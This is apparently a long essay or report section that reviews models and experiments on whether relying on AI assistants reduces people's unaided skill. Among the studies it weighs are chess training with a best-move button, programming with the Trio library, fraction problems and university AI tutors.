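Evidence from calculators gives some reason not to assume that delegation erodes skill. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), two reviews covering 79 and 54 classroom studies found that using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. With a large Δ, the model would have predicted that calculators weakened those skills. A calculator takes over a narrower part of the work than a general assistant does, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it shows that Δ has to be measured. If Δ were zero for some skill, no amount of delegation would erode that skill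 in the model.

### Nobody has fitted the models to people

All the numbers in this section's examples are illustrative. Huang and Vishnoi say that their model is meant to describe the general pattern and isn't calibrated to human behavior. They show how a researcher could estimate its parameters, but they use invented data. In their example, a learner goes from delegating 20% of her tasks to 38% over four periods, while her skill drops from 0.70 to 0.60. These figures imply a decay strength of about 2.4 and place her on the path to dependence.

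The two outcomes persisted when the model included noisy feedback, several skills, or AI work that depended partly on the learner's own work, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of the exact formulas. But every version assumes the same loop, in which delegating reduces practice and people delegate more when the AI does better work, so all of them are wrong if real people don't behave that way.

A proper test would follow people over many tasks and record how much they delegate. It would also have to make them do occasional, randomly chosen tasks without AI, because the tasks people choose to do themselves might be the easy ones.

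Huang and Vishnoi list results that would count against their model. One is that people's later unaided performance is unrelated to which side of the estimated boundary they started on. Another is that early reliance makes no difference to later skill among people who began equally skilled. The second is easier to check, because a researcher could randomly delay some people's access to the AI and test everyone without it months later.

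## Does using AI now reduce what people can do later without it?

Nobody seems to have run that exact test on people at work. In the closest experiments, researchers let some people use AI for a task, keep it from others, and then test everyone without it, usually the same day. The results matter for the theory because the office worker in the email example can end up worse off with the assistant than without it only if using it lowers her unaided performance.

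### Skill not gained and skill lost

People who use AI may do worse without it later because they have lost a skill, or because they never learned one they otherwise would have. A single test at the end can't show which happened. If an AI user scores 60 and a similar person who worked alone scores 70, both may have started at 50 and the AI user learned less, or both may have started at 70 and the AI user declined.

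Huang and Vishnoi's model includes both missed practice and skill decay, with Δ setting the strength of decay. The office worker already knows how to write emails, so her unaided work gets worse only if that skill decays. Most of the experiments studied learners, so they provide more evidence about missed practice than about decay.

How long an effect lasts also matters. A drop in performance ten minutes after using a chatbot could be gone by lunchtime.

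### Fractions with a chatbot, then without

Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, everyone got 15 fraction problems. One group could use a GPT-5 chatbot for the first 12. The researchers had given the chatbot every problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

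The second experiment repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension questions like those on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table shows how people did on the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved after AI use | Solved without earlier AI | Skipped after AI use | Skipped without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
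| 2. Fractions, better controlled | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost more of its weakest members than the AI group did.

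In the second experiment, everyone did three easy problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers used their results to decide whom to exclude. They dropped about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, and it disappeared before the final problems, as the chatbot did. With these changes, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or about one extra missed problem for every five or six people. The 6-point gap was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the difference in skipping was not (p = 0.24).

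The effect on reading was larger, with a gap of 13 points, but the sample was much smaller. For reading, the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.

The control group had just had ten minutes more practice, which is a simpler and more plausible explanation for the difference between the groups than adults forgetting how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. In both fraction experiments, one of the final three problems exactly repeated an earlier one, which the control group had already tackled by hand.

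Grace Liu and colleagues put more weight on persistence. They suggest that once people get used to instant answers, working alone feels slower and harder than before. Each problem a person hands over would then make the next one more tedious to do alone. This would also be an internality, because the person would get less out of unaided work even if their skill stayed the same. But the researchers did not test this explanation directly, and the second experiment gives it little support, since skipping did not clearly increase.

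They also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. These groups may have differed from the start, so the results don't show that asking for answers does harm or that asking for hints is safe. People who said they hadn't used the chatbot at all solved 89%, far more than the control group, although both groups had worked unaided throughout. Being offered a chatbot and ignoring it is unlikely to make anyone better at fractions, so these people were probably stronger or more motivated to begin with, and the three easy problems at the start didn't reveal it. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less motivated to begin with.

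Participants took the tests right after losing access to the chatbot, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up with daily use. If it fades within an hour, it should be the kind of side effect people notice most easily, because people in the coin experiments did best when the consequences of a choice showed up within the next few choices.

### Learning a programming library

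Missed learning is easier to see when people start with no knowledge of the subject. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 experienced Python programmers as they completed two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

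According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper reports a slightly smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to debug.

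People with the AI assistant were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to it. However, they all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
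| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who handed over all the coding finished first and learned little. Those who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer and scored about as well as programmers who had no assistant. These groups were tiny, though, and people chose for themselves how to use the AI. A programmer who keeps asking the AI to fix her code may be doing so because she is already lost.

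The participants in this experiment did not lose a skill, since none of them knew Trio at the start. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more, since agents do more of the work without requiring people to think through their requests. That seems plausible, but they did not test it.

### When access to AI helps people learn

An experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont was similar in length but had a nearly opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They let some students use AI and barred the others from using it. Everyone then took a test without AI, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

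Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations, or SD) on the first test, where the control group averaged 56%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 SD higher. These later results just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The estimate of the immediate gain is probably a little too high. Students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain. When they left out students who admitted breaking the rules, the gain fell to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

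One possible reason AI helped here but hurt in the programming experiment is that the researchers gave participants different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them a ticket in a cash lottery for every correct test answer. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150. By the researchers' count, 61% of the Middlebury students who used AI only had it explain things, 9% only had it do the work for them, and 27% did both.

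The 9% amounts to six or seven students. Graders rated the essays they wrote with AI 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, without AI, they wrote slightly worse essays than the control group and had slightly lower test scores, but with so few students, neither of these later differences is reliable.

The evidence that the kind of use matters is better, because some researchers have assigned the kind of use at random. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners toward using an AI as a tutor and compared them with others who used the same AI freely or differently. In four, including a school mathematics experiment with a tutor that withheld answers, the steered group did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In the other two, steering made no clear difference.

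Other experiments found gains from AI tutoring. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam in which they were paid for good results, and access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains in tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 earlier experiments that gave learners some form of AI and then tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD.

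So using AI does not always reduce what people can do later without it. But much of this research is not about delegation. A student who asks AI for an explanation and then writes the essay herself has delegated very little. The gains from tutoring don't rule out a loss of skill from delegation, and they mean that how often someone uses AI is a poor measure of its effect on her skills.

### After weeks, a semester or two years

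A test given weeks later is a better measure of what people retain. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 business students in Brazil to study topics in AI either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%, a large difference (0.68 SD). However, the reported statistics imply that only about 85 of the 120 students took the test. If weaker students were more likely to miss it in one group than in the other, the result could overstate or understate the difference.

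Barcaui's students directed their own study, whereas those at Middlebury sat in a supervised room and used nearly all of their 35 minutes with or without AI. Contractor and Reyes note that students outside a laboratory may use AI to finish sooner, and so could learn more per minute but less overall. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who spent as long on their homework as students without AI scored the same as those students. Because the students chose their own pace, this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits both experiments' results.

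Trials in real schools and universities last longer, and their results in 2026 were mixed. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reported a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who were behind in mathematics practiced on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor that gave hints rather than answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year compared with students who got the usual remedial lessons. Khan Academy achieves about the same gain without AI, and the tutor may have contributed nothing, because students seldom used it. The typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. A separate experiment with over 6,000 middle-school students in the same district, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found that those with AI support attempted fewer questions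 but got more of them right. Their gains on a test a week later were weak.

Most students in the Tennessee study ignored the tutor most of the time, even though it was free and one click away. A simple account of temptation does not easily explain this. However, the tutor refused to give answers, so asking it for help meant more thinking and offered little of the immediate relief that makes delegation attractive.

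*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying of these trials, which involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with an AI tutor than in sections without one. Across all courses, the estimated difference was 0.29 SD, with weaker statistical support. Students with the tutor also took part less in the course's online learning system, by 0.90 SD, and the estimated losses were larger among those whose parents had not gone to college.

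A final grade is an imperfect measure of what a student can do unaided, because it can include homework and participation. Students in the other sections could presumably also use ChatGPT on their own, so the study doesn't compare AI with no AI. Jing Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor drew students away from the course's existing activities. If so, the harm came from what students stopped doing rather than from the tutor's help. The office worker could similarly lose track of her clients' affairs because she no longer reads their emails closely enough to answer them.

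This result may not apply to other tools or courses. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built AI into their own classes, and learning rose by 0.32 SD. The researchers measured learning mostly with supervised paper exams, which test unaided performance better than final grades do. The estimate is imprecise (the plausible range is 0.06 to 0.59 SD), but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that months of AI use generally leave students knowing less.

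### Do skilled people get worse?

All of these students were still learning, and the programmers were still learning Trio. For people who already have a skill, the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. The doctors still did some examinations without it. The share of patients examined without AI in whom they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

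This is the kind of evidence that would support the theory, because experienced doctors got worse at unaided use of a skill they already had after several months of exposure to AI, and the drop had real consequences. But nobody assigned the AI at random. The patients who had ordinary examinations in the second period may have been different, or the doctors may have been busier. Grace Liu and colleagues class this study among the correlational evidence on deskilling. Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able when it was switched off, and they might recover within days if they had to work without it.

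Other evidence on working professionals is more reassuring. Contractor and Reyes mention a 2026 experiment by Autor and others in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Shen and Tamkin describe another experiment, on everyday writing, including performance reviews and a welcome email. AI improved the writing at the time, but the improvement disappeared when people did other tasks alone, so they had not learned from the AI but had not lost skill either.

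There is fairly good evidence that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them, which is enough to leave a trainee less skilled than she would have become with practice. The evidence is thinnest on the question that matters most for the office worker, which is whether an experienced writer gets worse at writing, and by how much and how fast. The answer is still largely a guess, and one observational study of doctors is not much to base it on. Skills surely fade somewhat with disuse, but Δ for email could easily be too small to outweigh the time saved.

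### A cost that people may have good reason to ignore

Even if using AI now reduces what people can do later without it, the experiments so far would not show that people meliorate, because melioration is about how people choose. When researchers decide who gets AI, they can measure its effect on later performance, but not whether people would have used it less if they had taken that effect into account.

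In Grace Liu and colleagues' experiments, people had no reason to consider how using AI would affect their later performance without it. They earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, and they weren't told in advance when the chatbot would disappear. Someone who wanted to finish quickly could do so by copying 12 answers and then skipping three problems. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study were in much the same position, since they were paid a flat fee and told to hurry. In one pilot, about a third of the people in a group meant to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. This shows how attractive AI was to them, but it is little evidence that they misjudged their own interests, since they had no obvious use for Trio afterward.

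Middlebury students did have a reason to learn, and most of those who used AI chose to have it explain things rather than write for them. Melioration would predict more delegation, since AI could produce a finished essay at once. But the first test was only minutes away, so the consequences of not learning were easy to keep in mind, and the students did not know about the second test.

In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave people more control over how much help they got. Their 132 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order. Everyone first worked alone for at least eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, some could ask a simulated AI to reveal the correct position of one object or of three. Everyone then worked alone again. Participants earned a bonus based on their points, and they lost 0.2 points for each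 request on a puzzle they went on to solve.

Wu and colleagues compared AI users with people who had not used AI but had started out equally fast and accurate. The 24 heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, later placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while their matches placed 4.99 correctly and took 78 seconds. The 36 light users did as well as their matches or slightly better. Most people in the study improved between the first and last stage, so the heavy users' deficit looks more like slower learning than lost skill.

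These people chose to ask for help even though they lost points for it, which is closer to what melioration describes. But because they chose, the comparison can't establish that heavy use caused the deficit. Researchers can use eight minutes of puzzles to match people on initial speed and accuracy, but not on how quickly they learn or how soon they get bored, and someone who was struggling to improve would have had more reason to ask. When Wu and colleagues compared the groups they had randomly assigned, people who could ask for three positions did no worse afterward, on average, than people who had no AI. Those who could ask for only one did somewhat worse, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.08).

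A better test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could let everyone use the same assistant as much as they liked, and tell a randomly chosen half that a well-paid test without AI would follow in a month. People who take later effects into account should delegate less if they expect the test, whereas meliorators should delegate about as much either way. A further group could work without the assistant, to show how much delegation lowers the test score. A 12-week experiment in chess clubs did part of this by letting some players decide how often to ask an AI for advice.

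## Does reliance on AI grow step by step, and do users notice?

The chess experiment comes closest so far to testing melioration with AI, because for three months it let players decide how much help to take. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani reported it in 2025 in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*. They recruited 216 chess club members for online training at home. According to Glessmer, in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the players had all trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. Each got $10 for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

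Rising use alone would not show that people meliorate. They may have found that the assistant is good, or knowingly accepted a later downside, as the forward-looking worker does in Caosun and Aral's model.

### A button that shows the best move

The players trained against a chess engine set to their own level. According to Poulidis's page about the platform, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the platform alerted players at important positions that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them the one they had missed and explained it. The researchers also gave a randomly chosen group a button that revealed the best move whenever they pressed it.

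Poulidis gives the main results in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*.

| | Alerts only | Alerts and button |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per game, first week | No button | About 5 |
| Requests per game, week 12 | No button | 11 |
| Training games completed | Baseline | 24% fewer |
| Improvement after 12 weeks | 64% | 30% |

According to Poulidis's page, both groups got the same automatic alerts, and one group also had the help button. PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help* instead reported that both groups got the same amount of help and that only the timing differed. Because the button was an addition, the experiment can't separate the effect of controlling one's own help from the effects of getting more help or seeing the answer before trying. This hardly matters for the office worker, since her assistant is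 also an extra option that produces finished work on request.

Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that students used the button sparingly at first and were pressing it every three to four moves by the end. That matches 11 requests per game if games lasted about 33 to 44 moves. At that length, the first week's five requests per game would be one every seven to nine moves, so even early use was considerable.

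These averages don't show whether individual players drifted. An average of 11 could mean that everyone rose gradually from 5 to 11, or that half stayed at 5 and the other half jumped to 17. Melioration predicts that use rises gradually for as long as the button has the advantage. At week 12 the players were still finding most of their moves themselves, so the experiment ended too early to show whether their use would have leveled off. If it had leveled off while the button still gave better moves, that would suggest players gave the later harm some weight, meaning a μ between 0 and 1.

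### What the extra help cost

The gap in learning was large, and Bastani says it persisted when the researchers retested players some weeks after the training. Completing 24% fewer games may explain part of the gap, because it means less practice whether or not the player presses the button in the remaining games. In surveys after the study, many players said that using the button reduced their sense of accomplishment and made training less rewarding. This is a second internality, separate from the loss of skill, because each request made the player's later training a little less enjoyable.

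Asking for help hurt learning when the position was difficult but within the player's reach. It had little effect when the position was very easy or far too hard. Players chose when to ask, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the two groups, but the result is plausible because people learn little from struggling with positions they have no hope of solving. The number of requests is therefore only a rough guide to the harm, and two players who each ask 11 times a game could lose very different amounts of learning.

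In training games, players with the button did better at first, but players without it kept improving and eventually caught up. By then, a player who asked for the best move 11 times a game was playing no better than players who couldn't ask. She had no way to see this, because at each position she was comparing the engine's move with the one she would have found herself.

Glessmer reports that both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part. This suggests that players with the button lost part of the platform's benefit but still gained from joining, although the members who had not taken part may have been less keen to begin with.

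### What the players knew

Poulidis and his co-authors concluded from surveys after the study that students "knowingly over-relied" on the AI, and Bastani also mentions follow-up interviews. One student told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." These responses are good evidence that some players understood the problem by the end, but weaker evidence that they understood it in week 3, when their use was rising. People who have just finished a training program and answered questions about it may see their habits more clearly than they did at the time.

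While they trained, players could see a profile page that summarized their completed games, quiz results, use of tips and quality of moves over time. The page was close to the usage summary discussed earlier and showed performance alongside use, yet average requests still more than doubled. Both groups had the page, so the experiment doesn't show whether use would have risen faster without it. A leaderboard also ranked players on engagement and performance. If moves made with the button counted toward the ranking, pressing it could improve a player's rank as well as save effort.

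When asked which kind of training they would want in future, 40% of the players who had the button chose "no tips", the most common choice. This suggests that some had noticed a problem, since they would otherwise have had little reason to give up help. But "no tips" would also remove the automatic alerts, which some players may just have found annoying.

Strong players also asked for too much help, so skill did not protect them. More motivated players, those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, lost substantially less learning, though they still lost some. The researchers report these differences for learning but not for the rise in requests, so it isn't clear whether motivated players increased their requests more slowly, or increased them just as fast and made up for some of the lost learning in another way.

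This experiment fits the model better than any other evidence on repeated AI use. The players' use of AI rose, and they apparently gave too little weight to its downside. The main doubt is when they noticed that downside.

### Asking for answers at school

Records of ordinary schoolwork cover longer periods but show less about how students choose. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, followed students' work on math problems over ten years and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent and the knowledge they built. They point out that surveys asking students about their own habits had found little change. If both findings are right, many students either haven't noticed the change or don't report it. But the students may have wanted only to finish their homework, in which case they gave up learning they didn't value.

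Specht and Oertel studied high school programming classes in which students could ask a language model questions. In one group, students who asked for solutions more often did worse on the exam, though struggling students may have needed to ask more. In another group, which had no guidance, students kept asking for help in unproductive ways, and their engagement eventually declined. A meliorator would behave like this, since her immediate results give her no reason to stop, but so would a student who doesn't care about programming.

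People do respond to an immediate cost of asking for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment, much like the one by Wu and colleagues, in which people made more requests when requests were cheaper. This result does not show that they overlooked the later downsides of asking.

### Feeling that one has learned

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) measured three times over four weeks how well people could tell real news from fake without help. In each session, 67 participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

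The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. On new items, which people judged immediately after using it, accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Nearly all the drop came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

A lasting loss of skill should also have lowered accuracy at the start of each session, before people talked to the chatbot. That accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance (p = 0.13). Rani and colleagues accept that the larger drop may partly reflect tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot, and that people partly recovered between sessions. Their study had no group that did the task without AI, so some of the decline may have other causes.

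Rani and colleagues call 18 of the participants (27%) "progressive learners". These people were skeptical of the AI at first, but by week 4 they said it had taught them to spot false information. Rani and colleagues write that this group's performance in fact declined. However, the decline they report is the average for all 67 participants. They give no separate scores for these 18, who may have done better or worse than the rest. The groups are also not clearly distinct, because Rani and colleagues use the same participant, with much the same quotations, to illustrate both people who grew skeptical of the AI and people who grew dependent on it.

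Participants expressed agreement with the chatbot more often over time, up from 20.9% to 28.5% by a count of key phrases. But the researchers had removed every item that the AI got wrong in testing, so people who came to agree with the chatbot more were learning that it was reliable. The increase therefore isn't clear evidence of uncritical acceptance. Participants also had to discuss every item with the chatbot, so they couldn't choose to use it more. The study suggests a possible downside that some people did not notice, but it isn't evidence of melioration.

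Other research gives better evidence that users misjudge themselves. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes an experiment in which 452 people did a task, some with AI and some without. The AI users did better but overestimated their own scores, even though they could earn a bonus for an accurate estimate. They misjudged how well they did with the AI, rather than how well they would do without it. A similar mistake would make delegating an email seem more valuable to the office worker than it is, so she would delegate even more than a well-informed meliorator would.

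### How delegation spreads between tasks

The office worker began by delegating a reply to one angry client and ended up delegating two-line replies. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied one way this could happen in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 240 people three tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each. In every round, a person either answered alone or let a simulated AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The AI was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

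People carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If two people's estimates of its accuracy differed by 10 percentage points at the end of one task, their expectations for the next task differed by 3 to 4 points in the same direction, before either had seen the AI do that task.

They also changed their minds slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change of opinion with the one that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would recommend:

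change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of rounds so far, and n₀ is the number of rounds of evidence the person's starting opinion is worth. Someone who starts at 50%, with an opinion worth four rounds, should move to 60% after seeing one correct answer, since 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. On average, people moved about half as far as they should, which would take this person to 55%.

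Together, these two habits could make delegation spread. A worker impressed by the assistant's replies to angry clients may expect it to be good at summarizing contracts, try it, and be slow to notice that it isn't. The habits could also stop delegation from spreading, since a bad first impression would carry over and fade just as slowly. Biswas and colleagues treat starting fresh on each task as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. Without other information, it is reasonable to think an assistant good at one task may be good at another.

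People decided whether to delegate based mainly on how accurate they thought the AI was, and less on how confident they were in themselves. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, skilled learners cut back on AI use because they compare their own work with the AI's. If real users mostly consider how accurate the AI seems, this correction will be weaker than in the model.

Using the AI in this experiment did not change what anyone could do or earn in later rounds, so the experiment can't show whether people would ignore such an effect (an internality). It does support the part of the theory in which people delegate according to the payoffs they currently expect.

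### How users describe dependence

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, all of whom used chatbots at least weekly, to describe AI dependence in writing. Seventy-four agreed that they felt dependent themselves. They typically used chatbots several times a day and said that their use had "increased a lot", while the others typically used them several times a week and said that it had "increased a little". Session length did not distinguish the two groups. We would expect this from Herrnstein and Prelec's idea of distributed choices, since the habit consists of many small requests rather than a few long ones.

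Some of the written answers closely match the theory. One programmer had noticed their coding skills starting to atrophy, but added that "spending hours unaided on a problem has a low return on investment". The programmer was comparing current payoffs while aware of the later effect. Another participant turned to chatbots "too quickly" despite knowing that doing the work unaided would probably be good. A third said that having AI do schoolwork had reduced how much they learned, and also reported better grades.

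Other answers may describe sensible delegation. One person used AI to get through material that "will not help me further down the road". If that is true, delegating it had no later downside for the person to ignore.

People can also feel dependent on AI without relying on it too much. Milton and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots", and even those who called themselves dependent typically disagreed. Many of them may need the chatbot as people need a car, without wishing they used it less. In these accounts, people remember their use growing, and some felt a downside that they accepted or failed to resist. The accounts can't show that anyone's abilities declined, because nobody tested those abilities.

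### Knowing about the harm and continuing

The chess players and some of Milton and colleagues' participants knew in general terms what they were losing. So did the people in the 1993 experiment who could state the right rule but didn't follow it. Their behavior is evidence against a purely cognitive explanation of melioration, but not against the whole theory, which also covers later effects that people know about but give too little weight.

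However, users can know that a habit is harmful without knowing how much harm the next request will do. Suppose a chess player makes an average of eight requests per game over 100 games (the number of games is invented). Even if those 800 requests caused the whole 34-point gap in improvement, each one reduced her improvement by only about 0.04 points. She could believe that the button was ruining her chess and also believe, correctly, that pressing it once more would make no noticeable difference. This is narrow bracketing even though she knows everything important, so she needs a way to act on the total harm rather than more information about it.

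She may also understand the harm each request does and still find the button too tempting. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, analyze a junior researcher who chooses between a project with an immediate reward and a bigger one with a later reward. AI improves a low-skilled researcher's chances of success but prevents her from learning by doing. If immediate rewards are tempting and resisting them takes effort, AI can leave her worse off even if she never uses it, because she has to keep resisting. In the same model, AI can also lead people to acquire more skill.

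This gives a way to tell temptation from simple melioration. If players merely follow the better immediate payoff, having the button should not harm a player who never presses it, whereas temptation may make even that player enjoy the games less and play fewer of them. One student's complaint to the researchers suggested temptation: "I want to think for myself, not use the button." But a fair test would need to compare players who would have ignored the button anyway, with and without it on the screen.

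The theory could become too flexible. If meliorating describes both people who don't know that heavy use hurts their unaided performance and people who know but carry on, it would fit almost any heavy user. Staddon's complaint about vague definitions would then apply again. Researchers could reduce this risk by asking players each week, before they train, to predict their unaided test scores with heavy use of the button and with none, and to say how much use they think would be best for them. Players who predict no difference are unaware of the harm. Those who correctly predict lower scores from heavy use and use the button as much as they think best have accepted the harm, so the theory does not apply to them. Only players who predict lower scores and still use the button more than they think best would show that awareness had failed to change their behavior.

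Temptation could explain why a player who knows better presses the button, but not why she presses it twice as often in week 12 as in week 1. Melioration predicts a gradual rise, but so do several explanations in which the player doesn't neglect the future.

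## What else could explain growing reliance on AI?

People can use an assistant more and more for months because it improves, they learn to trust it, or their employer demands more output. They may also turn to it because they want relief now, even though they clearly see the later harm.

### When it makes sense to let a skill go

The simplest alternative to melioration is justified adoption, in which people use AI more because it is worth using more. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes a study of developers at 500 companies that used the coding tool Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026. Weekly messages per user rose 44% over a period in which two much stronger models came out. Simple requests rose 22% and complex ones 68%, and developers took four to six weeks to move on to harder tasks. They seem to have been learning what a better tool could do. The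 office worker's use of AI drifted the other way, from hard emails to two-line replies. But Cursor has a commercial interest in the findings, and without a comparison group that kept the old models, we can't tell how much of the rise the new ones caused.

In experiments, people also rely on AI more where it performs better. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants given no special incentive accepted an AI's suggestion without trying the problem themselves 73% of the time where the AI outperformed humans and 22% of the time where humans outperformed the AI.

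The argument is strongest if the AI stays better than the person could ever become. Losing the skill then lowers her output only when the AI is unavailable, wrong or in need of checking, and her only other loss is whatever she valued in the skill itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant fails on one email in 50, and that on those emails a practiced writer earns 8 points and a rusty one 2. Being rusty then lowers her average by 6/50, or 0.12 points per email. If staying in practice means writing one email in four by hand, and the assistant's lead on those is 4 points, practice lowers her average by 1 point per email. She should let the skill go unless the assistant fails on at least about one email in six, or the emails it fails on matter far more.

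Practice may even take more effort as its value falls. In the model by Singh and colleagues, workers need more deliberate engagement to keep their skill when failures become rarer, because failures no longer give them that practice.

In Caosun and Aral's model, much depends on the AI's quality. The table uses the same illustrative settings as before, in which a worker without AI produces 1, but with higher values of α, the AI's contribution regardless of who uses it.

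| AI's contribution (α) | AI share, worker who looks ahead | Her final output | AI share, worker who ignores the future | Her final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.98 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 38% | 1.05 | 75% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.23 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 88% | 1.55 | 100% | 1.50 |

At α = 1.5, the worker who looks ahead loses more than a third of her skill but ends up producing more than she did before. At α = 2.5, the worker who ignores the future loses all her skill but produces 50% more than she would without AI, and only 3% less than the worker who looks ahead. In this model, full delegation beats working without AI once α − γ exceeds the worker's highest possible skill. As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, a better AI increases delegation but makes it less harmful to output. Caosun and Aral give templated correspondence as an example of work where full automation leaves people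 better off, and that may describe many of the office worker's emails.

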